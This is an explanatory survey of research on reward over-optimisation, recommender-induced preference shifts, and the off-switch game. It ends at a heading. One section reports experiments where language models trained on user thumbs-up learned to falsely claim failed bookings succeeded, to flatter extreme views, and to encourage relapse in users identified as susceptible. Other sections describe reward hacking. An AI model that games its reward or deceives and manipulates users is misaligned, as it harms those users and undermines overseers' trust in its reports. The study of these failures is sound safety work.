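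A proxy is safe to optimise, however hard the system tries, if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Such a pair of rewards is called unhackable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof that, across all possible policies, including randomised ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank policies identically. In every other case, the proof shows that a harmful change exists, but not that a system will find it. How soon systems find such changes is an empirical question.

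### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 series. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons, optimised a language model against each of these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised using both best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself towards higher proxy scores.

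To measure how far optimisation had moved a policy P from the original policy Q, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

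where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. In both formulas, the gold reward rises and then falls. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be worked out directly. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when the system picks from about 150 answers. It drops to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000, while the proxy score keeps going up.

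The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to the optimiser's curse and most of β to failures on unfamiliar answers. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

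The experiment can't measure how far the labels depart from what people want, because the gold model is right by definition. A real system would have that error as well, because people's behaviour is a poor guide to their preferences.

### What has changed since 2022

The same rise and fall has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

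Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL, the best achievable gain is roughly

gain = constant × √min(log M, K)

The square root comes from the same mathematics as the hundred hotels, since the highest of n normal draws grows roughly with √(2 log n). The formula implies that a designer should loosen the KL limit only as fast as log M grows. If the limit loosens faster, there is too little data to support further gains and the system risks over-optimising. The formula also implies that returns diminish steeply. In its simplest form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, multiplies the achievable gain by about 1.4.

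To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell the two apart. When they added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent, below the 97 to 99 per cent reported in the paper's abstract. The labels all came from a model, and the optimisation only selected or reweighted answers that had already been generated, so the rule still needs testing with human preferences and actual training.

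*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports mixed evidence on whether more capable systems make the problem worse. More capable agents often reach a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Larger reward models help, and under direct alignment a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model hardly mattered, but they compared only two sizes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), evaluators that reason more are not necessarily more robust to over-optimisation.

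The same survey reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, with smaller benefits each time. The 2022 formula predicts this under some simplifying assumptions. Splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd × log k to the final reward. A second round adds 0.69βd, while an eleventh adds less than 0.10βd.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines this problem in extremely capable systems whose objectives are fixed and judge only outcomes, such as how few power cuts an energy grid has. An untrained agent in charge of the grid's software would do neither good nor harm, because it couldn't get a code change accepted. A superintelligent agent would find whatever outcome scores highest, and most ways of scoring highly on a flawed measure may look nothing like a working grid.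 The paper gives conditions under which specifying a safe objective would take more information than a designer could practically supply. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Real tasks may not meet these conditions, but the 600-word summaries have the same structure on a small scale.

### Penalising disagreement between models

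If reward models make different mistakes, a designer can train several and distrust the answers on which they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two models with separate pretraining (the first stage, on general text) disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time on two of the tasks. Optimising a language model against one of them widened the disagreement.

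How a designer combines the scores matters. In this example, five models score three draft replies. Draft A exploits a fault in the first model, draft B is sound, and draft C is padded in a way that all five models overrate.

| Draft | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

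A scores higher than B on the first model alone and on a plain average of the models, but lower on the median and the penalised mean. C scores higher than both under every rule, because the models all make the same mistake about it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five models were more robust than single models, especially when each member was pretrained separately. But summaries still became too short when the ensemble rewarded factual accuracy and too wordy when it rewarded quality, and assistants still overused stock answer formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model trained against several evaluators. The model improved at school mathematics for a while, then lost accuracy while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

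The scores also need a common zero for a median or minimum across reward models to be meaningful. Bradley-Terry scores have none, so one model might score a pair of answers near 100 and another might score the same pair near 0. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Training and running five models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layer or in small sets of added weights. The ensembles with added weights have worked better against reward hacking. But sharing a network makes the members less diverse, and separate pretraining helped most in the 2023 experiments.

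Pessimism also penalises options that are good but unfamiliar. If our email user has never received a message from a charity she would love to support, the models may disagree about such a message simply because they have no data on it. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a pessimistic method can succeed where one that acts on its best estimate fails, but the proof requires the data to cover the good options.

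### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also discourage the system from straying far from a policy that already behaves acceptably, usually by subtracting a KL penalty:

maximise expected score − λ × KL(new policy, trusted policy)

The best policy under this rule multiplies each action's probability in the trusted policy by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a trusted email policy archives 90 per cent of messages that look unwanted and deletes 10 per cent, and a faulty reward model scores deletion one point higher than archiving. The share deleted rises to 23 per cent with λ = 1 and to 86 per cent with λ = 0.25.

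The penalty limits real improvements just as much. If deletion really were better by one point, the system with λ = 1 would still archive three quarters of the messages. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL, the penalty did not raise the gold reward, though they warn this could depend on training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. A policy's expected score can then rise without limit while its KL divergence from the trusted policy goes to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time, but very occasionally gives an answer that gets a far higher score than it deserves.

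To see why, suppose the chance of a score above x under the trusted policy is 1/x³ (a heavy tail) or e^−x (a light one). The new policy produces scores above some cut-off more often and otherwise acts as before. In each row, it raises the average score by 10 or more.

| Cut-off | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
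| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The penalty for this trick stays at about 10 with the light tail, no matter how the policy carries it out, but almost vanishes with the heavy tail. In the heavy-tailed case, the user gets barely more than she did from the trusted policy. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so ordinary training might not find one.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite. If there is no upper limit on true value, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without bound. This result can fail when errors are not independent of true value. In one example, true value is normally distributed, and the model makes errors only on answers of middling value. Selecting for ever higher scores then leads back to middling answers, because the model never overrates the excellent ones.

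Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. They suspect that over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depended on true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

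Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can leave a trading agent, for example, with no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Sampling from the better options

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed quantilisation in 2016. The system ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the policy's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. If q = 0.1 and the hundred hotels are equally likely to begin with, the system picks one of the ten highest-scoring hotels at random. On average, that hotel scores about 2.4 and is worth about 1.2, while the top-scoring hotel is worth about 1.8.

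The system loses 0.6 but gains a guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward model. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If one of the hundred hotels is a scam that the model rates highest, an assistant that takes the top score books it every time, while one that uses q = 0.1 books it one time in ten.

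This also blocks the trick that defeats a KL penalty. In the first row of the table above, the heavy-tailed policy makes a vastly overrated answer ten million times as likely as before, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could make it at most ten times as likely.

A one-in-ten chance of a scam may still be far too high. Over 20 bookings, the traveller would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one. The guarantee is only as good as the trusted policy, and a designer who wants less risk has to choose a larger q and accept less improvement. A smaller q doesn't necessarily bring more value. Kwa and colleagues analyse a similar method, which accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold far enough brings the average true value back to what it was with no threshold.

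### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The defences so far take the reward as given and limit how far the system pursues it. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues proposed in 2017, questions the reward itself. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and it probably leads to good behaviour in those. It may say little about what she wants elsewhere. The system therefore treats the stated reward as evidence and forms a posterior over the rewards she might have intended:

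P(intended reward, given stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward, given intended reward and the situations in mind) × prior probability

The middle term is high if following the stated reward in those situations would have scored well on the intended reward, compared with following the other rewards she could have stated.

Suppose our email user, thinking of a typical week of newsletters and notifications, tells her assistant to keep the inbox as small as possible. Then a letter arrives from the tax office. The assistant starts with a 90 per cent probability that she only wants a small inbox and a 10 per cent probability that she also needs official letters. Deleting the letter is worth 1 in the first case and −50 in the second. The week she had in mind included no official letters, so she would have given the same instruction in either case. The instruction is therefore not evidence for either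 case, and the probabilities stay the same. Deleting the letter has an expected utility of 0.9 − 5.0, or −4.1, so the assistant should leave it alone.

The answer would change if that week had included several official letters. Someone who needed them would then have been, say, one twentieth as likely to give such an instruction. The probability that she needs them would fall to about 0.6 per cent, and deleting the letter would have an expected utility of about 0.7.

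Inverse reward design deals directly with omitted attributes, because the assistant no longer assumes that the user is indifferent to whatever the instructions leave out. But the assistant has to know which situations the user was thinking of, and how good people are at choosing instructions that produce what they want. The second requires a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to work out how it would have behaved under many possible rewards. A cautious planner may also refuse to act in every unfamiliar situation, which would make the assistant safe but not very useful. Finally, the assistant can only be uncertain about distinctions it can represent. If it has no feature that separates a tax letter from a newsletter, it will treat the letter as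 another message to clear.

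## What happens when a system's actions change what its users want?

A system that deals with the same person every day may change that person's preferences as well as serve them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues study induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want caused by what a recommender shows them. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the service has more content for them or because people with strong tastes click more than people with mild ones. A recommender that is rewarded for satisfying users over time can therefore gain by moving them towards the easier tastes. If training keeps whatever sequences of recommendations score well, it will keep the ones that make users easier to please, even if nobody programmed the system to do this.

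Suppose a viewer likes nature documentaries, and each day's documentary is worth 1 to her. Her video service has much more celebrity gossip. It could show her a documentary every day, or it could spend the first day on a gossip sampler that she gets nothing from, after which she would lose interest in documentaries and enjoy gossip at 2 a day. Over ten days, the two plans compare like this.

| Plan | By her old tastes | By her new tastes | By the tastes she has each day |
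|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her tastes alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shift them | 0 | 18 | 18 |

A service that chooses the plan with the highest total of daily satisfaction will shift a user's tastes. On day ten she is happy with the result, although on day one she would have called it a waste of ten days. She is right about her own tastes both times, so a more accurate preference model wouldn't settle whether shifting them is the better plan.

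The better choice also depends on the length of the plan. Over n days, leaving her tastes alone yields n and shifting them yields 2(n − 1). The two totals are equal at two days, and shifting yields more from three days on.

### Which tastes should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt the standard model of decisions over time, in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. In their version, an action can also change the person's reward function, and so how she rates outcomes. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best by every reward function she could come to have.

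In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. As with the viewer, a system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Most people would object to that for reasons the numbers don't capture. Suppose the viewer instead spent the first day in a dull piano lesson and the next nine enjoying an instrument she had never cared about before. The table would be the same, but few people would blame the teacher. Carroll and colleagues make this point with other stories and conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right answer.

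They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. The table applies each to the viewer, assuming that her tastes wouldn't have changed without the service and that leaving them alone counts as inaction.

| Preferences that count | Plan for the viewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Shift | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Shift | Allows any influence that she approves of afterwards |
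| Those she starts with | Leave alone | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Those she has at each moment, using only plans that don't alter how they develop | Leave alone | May rule out nearly everything except inaction |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Ignores harm that comes later, and limits what the system can do |
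| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as good as inaction | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule also excludes a plan if another permitted plan would be better by one set of preferences and no worse by the rest. It allows influence that a person would accept under all her possible sets of preferences, which might include some teaching or therapy. But if the piano pupil's original preferences favored keeping her evenings free, the rule forbids the lessons.

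A system that counts only a user's initial preferences has no reason to make her easier to please, but it can still change what she wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The same happens if the assistant uses the preferences he would have had without its influence, because he would still have longed to be a poet.

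Users' preferences may also have been shaped before the system learns them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his tastes, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have drifted away from conspiracy theories. Retraining on his latest preferences might not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy content.

These rules have rough counterparts in practice. Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement score each click by the user's tastes at that moment. Standard training on human feedback is closer to the second rule, since people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattering them or leaving something out can score as well as one that helped them.

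A system that plans less far ahead has less incentive to change what people want, because it has fewer ways to influence them and less time to recover the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences, where a change can't be reversed. They prove that a system that counts preferences as they are at each moment will favour the change if it plans far enough ahead and the change leads to a higher long-run average. The viewer example meets this condition, since the average is 2 a day with the change and 1 without it.

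But a system that plans only a short way ahead can miss the harm its influence does. Clickbait gets a click today but makes the user trust the service less tomorrow, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube's engineers explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. A designer therefore can't remove the problem by choosing how far ahead the system plans.

These examples are all tiny, and they assume that the system knows exactly how each action changes the person. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when they change.

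### Estimating a shift before it happens

The 2022 paper offers a more practical approach, which is to predict how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. The method uses records of the items people saw and the ones they chose.

1. The designer assumes a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item.
2. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her current preferences. Training adjusts it until those estimates, put through the choice model, predict what she chose next.
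3. To test a new recommender, the network estimates her preferences, the recommender picks items to show, and the choice model simulates her choice. The simulated choice joins her history, and the process repeats.

The result is a forecast of how her preferences would develop. Carroll and colleagues judge whether a shift is a problem by comparing it with shifts they consider reasonably safe. One is no change at all. Another is a "natural" shift, which they approximate by how her tastes would change if she saw items at random.

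They then train the recommender on a combined score:

score = engagement + a × value by her initial tastes + b × value by her natural tastes

The viewer's natural tastes are the same as her initial ones, so leaving her alone scores 10 + 10(a + b), while shifting her tastes scores 18. The recommender leaves her alone if a + b is more than 0.8. Over 100 days, a + b would have to be more than 0.98, so a longer plan needs a stronger penalty to prevent the shift.

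Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows average totals. The penalised system weights all three parts of the score equally.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

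The unpenalised long-term system moved nearly everyone's tastes to the same point, and its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalised system's high sum is unsurprising because it was trained on that sum. The loss of engagement is more informative. The paper describes it as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which a company would certainly notice.

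These systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real designer would have to train on the network's forecasts instead, which also worked. The true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. However, the network estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two systems correctly but made the worse one look much less harmful than it was.

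The method depends on the choice model, which is another assumption about behaviour that data can't supply, though the preference estimates held up fairly well when the researchers used a somewhat wrong one. The assumption of random recommendations is stranger, because nobody is shown only random videos, and a viewer who discovers a love of opera through a good recommender has shifted "unnaturally" by this measure.

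### Asking which changes people would welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the penalty because some users are glad that a recommender changed their tastes, and analyzing what caused a change cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. They propose that the system learn users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences.

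Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't. She can also want to like something she doesn't, as one of the two researchers wants to like mushrooms because he feels he is missing out. And she may care how her tastes change. She might be happy to come to like jazz by exploring it, but resent a service that steered her to it to keep her subscribed.

The system could tell users before showing them something that would change their preferences, and ask whether they mind. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content. The system could also show users its estimate of what they like. If it tells someone that she seems to have developed a taste for 1970s musicals, she can confirm it or say that it was a one-off.

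This would separate the viewer from the piano pupil, even though their numbers were identical. Asked on day one, the viewer would presumably say no to becoming a gossip fan, while the pupil might say she has always wished she liked playing. The formal model in the 2024 paper can't represent this difference directly, because its reward functions rate what happens to a person but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

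Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system that needs permission to change someone's preferences has a reason to change her meta-preferences first. They consider meta-preferences more stable, since passing a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change both, and nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Asking about her preferences over meta-preferences raises the same problem, because the system could try to change those too.

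Asking for consent also requires an accurate forecast, and the forecasts above were accurate only for simulated users. Even with a perfect forecast, it is hard to know when to ask. A thousand videos might change a user a great deal, but a single video hardly changes anyone, so asking before each one would be tiresome and nearly always unnecessary. Asking about the whole year ahead would be more meaningful, but the user would have to judge a taste she has never had.

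### When a recommendation changes the decision by itself

A system can also affect what someone wants temporarily, during a single decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes two effects of a recommendation. It may tell the person something, and it makes going against it feel worse if she turns out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice risks more criticism if the defendant reoffends than a judge who had no advice. Even when no one else is watching, people may feel a loss more strongly if they could have avoided it by following the recommendation.

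Suppose a traveller can buy a flexible ticket or a cheap one. If the trip goes ahead, the flexible ticket wastes $100. If she has to cancel, the cheap one loses her $300. Without advice, she should buy the flexible ticket when the chance of cancelling is above

100 / (100 + 300) = 25 per cent

Now her assistant recommends the flexible ticket. If she ignored it and then had to cancel, she would feel as though she had lost another $100. Her threshold falls to

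100 / (100 + 300 + 100) = 20 per cent

She puts the chance of cancelling at 22 per cent. The cheap ticket has an expected loss of $66 and the flexible one $78, so she should buy the cheap one. The extra regret makes the cheap ticket feel like an expected loss of $88, so she buys the flexible one. Her decision would change in this way, with her estimate still at 22 per cent, even if she knew the recommendation came from a coin toss.

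This is a problem because she may know things that the assistant doesn't, such as how firm her plans are, and the extra regret makes her rely less on that knowledge. It also makes her purchase a less reliable sign of her taste. If the assistant doesn't account for this, it will conclude that she is cautious and recommend flexible tickets more often.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm make fewer recommendations if people are reluctant to override them, and that it output "don't know" when its prediction is least certain. This signals that the case is close and leaves the person free to use her own knowledge. People may also read a recommendation into a risk score, so withholding the score can improve decisions even though it gives people less information.

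The paper is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how much extra regret people feel. But it cites a 2023 study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Some chatbot developers want to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

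Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- asked about political topics, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view;
- in therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to go back to drugs or violence;
- when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead;
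- when a booking failed, it learned to say that it had succeeded, which users couldn't check.

Agreeing with a user or lying to her exploits the preferences she already has. The booking assistant also learned to try to change those preferences, which is closer to the viewer's case. When it couldn't book a trip, it sometimes discouraged the user from going, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather. If she no longer wanted the trip, she would have no reason to complain that she didn't get it.

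Some users wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers also trained models on mixed groups. They described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

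The usual safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training material, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another model often helped more. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then did more to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was worse at recognising.

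When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

Simulated users can't show how many real people would reward this kind of behaviour, or how clearly those people's messages would identify them. The researchers set up the simulation so that a user who tries something harmful has a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. The simulation also ends with the conversation, so the user can't regret it later. The 2022 experiments have the same weakness. Their simulated users adopted whatever tastes they expected the recommender to serve well, and were more predictable with some tastes than with others,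 so manipulation was bound to be rewarded. Simulations like these can show that a system will learn to exploit a weakness if it exists, but not that real people have it.

Williams and colleagues argue that their result requires only a small minority of real users to be susceptible, which seems plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too flattering. Repeating the therapy experiment on real users would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

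### Changing the feeds of real people

Experiments on social media can test whether a ranking algorithm changes its users. They usually measure political attitudes rather than tastes in content, so they are only indirect evidence about the viewer's case.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of X users in the United States in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, some saw fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more.

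Participants rated the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with control groups whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are small, and the confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). In all, 74 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

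The study shows that a feed can change people, but not that the change would benefit the platform, since it found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time on the site. A system that learned only from engagement might therefore not have learned to cause the change.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation from changes such as switching users to a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible reason. It reports a 2023 experiment that switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. The experiment involved 4,965 people in the United States, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

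Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that people who had moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were more engaged after seven weeks and had shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on opinions were about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small. The study detected no effect on which party people supported.

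Part of the explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If the effects of early exposure last, an experiment that turns an algorithm off won't measure the effects it has already had. Any method that compares a system with its absence has a similar problem, because the preferences someone has after leaving a recommender aren't the ones she would have had without it. Gauthier and colleagues studied a real algorithm that raised engagement and shifted opinions, which is closer to the ten-day example than anything in Piccardi's study. But the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm raised engagement by shifting opinions. It may have just promoted posts that people responded to, with the shift as a side effect.

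The largest follow-up, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared the rankings used by Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives, such as promoting compassionate posts or adding news from reliable sources. It covered 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100.

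Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier study. The comparison is a little generous, since Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warm towards their own. The result was only just significant, and seven of the ten main outcomes showed no significant effect, though all five alternatives had effects in the same direction. The researchers think the effect would be larger if a platform applied such a ranking to everyone, including on phones, where their extension didn't work.

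People in this experiment became slightly less hostile but reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the drop in reported experience came from two of the alternatives, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Another, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in reported experience. Time on the site fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, so a company that judged the change by usage alone would have had a reason to adopt it on X but not on the other two.

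## When should a system wait for the user's permission?

A social feed ranks hundreds of posts a day, and nobody could approve each one in advance. An assistant that books flights or deletes files takes fewer, larger steps, so it can show its user its plan and wait for her answer. Horvitz's thresholds determine when a question is worth the interruption. They don't address why a system would accept a refusal, or whether it needs permission when her approval is already certain.

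### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the first of these problems with a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without asking the human. It can propose the action and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her. The robot aims to maximise her utility, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to her.

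Suppose an assistant could swap a traveller's flight for a cheaper one that leaves the evening before. The swap is worth 10 to her with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 she has a dinner that evening she can't miss, and the swap is worth −50.

| Choice | If the swap suits her (0.9) | If it doesn't (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap without asking | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Leave the booking alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
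| Propose the swap and wait | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is worth 5 more than acting because she blocks the bad swap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The gain over the next best choice is

gain from waiting = the smaller of [P(good) × average benefit when good] and [P(bad) × average harm when bad]

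For the flight, these are 9 and 5, so the gain is 5. This gain is the value of information again, because her answer tells the assistant whether the swap is good. The robot doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, because it accepts a refusal as evidence that the action would have hurt her. A robot would gain nothing by waiting to see whether lightning struck it, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

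People do make mistakes, of course. If the traveller misjudges a proposal with probability e, whether it is good or bad, then

value of waiting = 9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9 − 14e

Waiting is better than acting until e reaches 5/14, or about 36 per cent. The paper itself uses a logistic formula like Bradley-Terry's, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With that formula, waiting is better until she refuses about 44 per cent of the good swaps and approves about 22 per cent of the bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, on the grounds that the original's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. In that solution, the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

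By the same reasoning, a robot sometimes should not wait for permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of that.

Making a robot less sure what the user wants strengthens its incentive to wait for permission, but can also make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it couldn't tell which of them was worth proposing.

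### A model that leaves out the bad case

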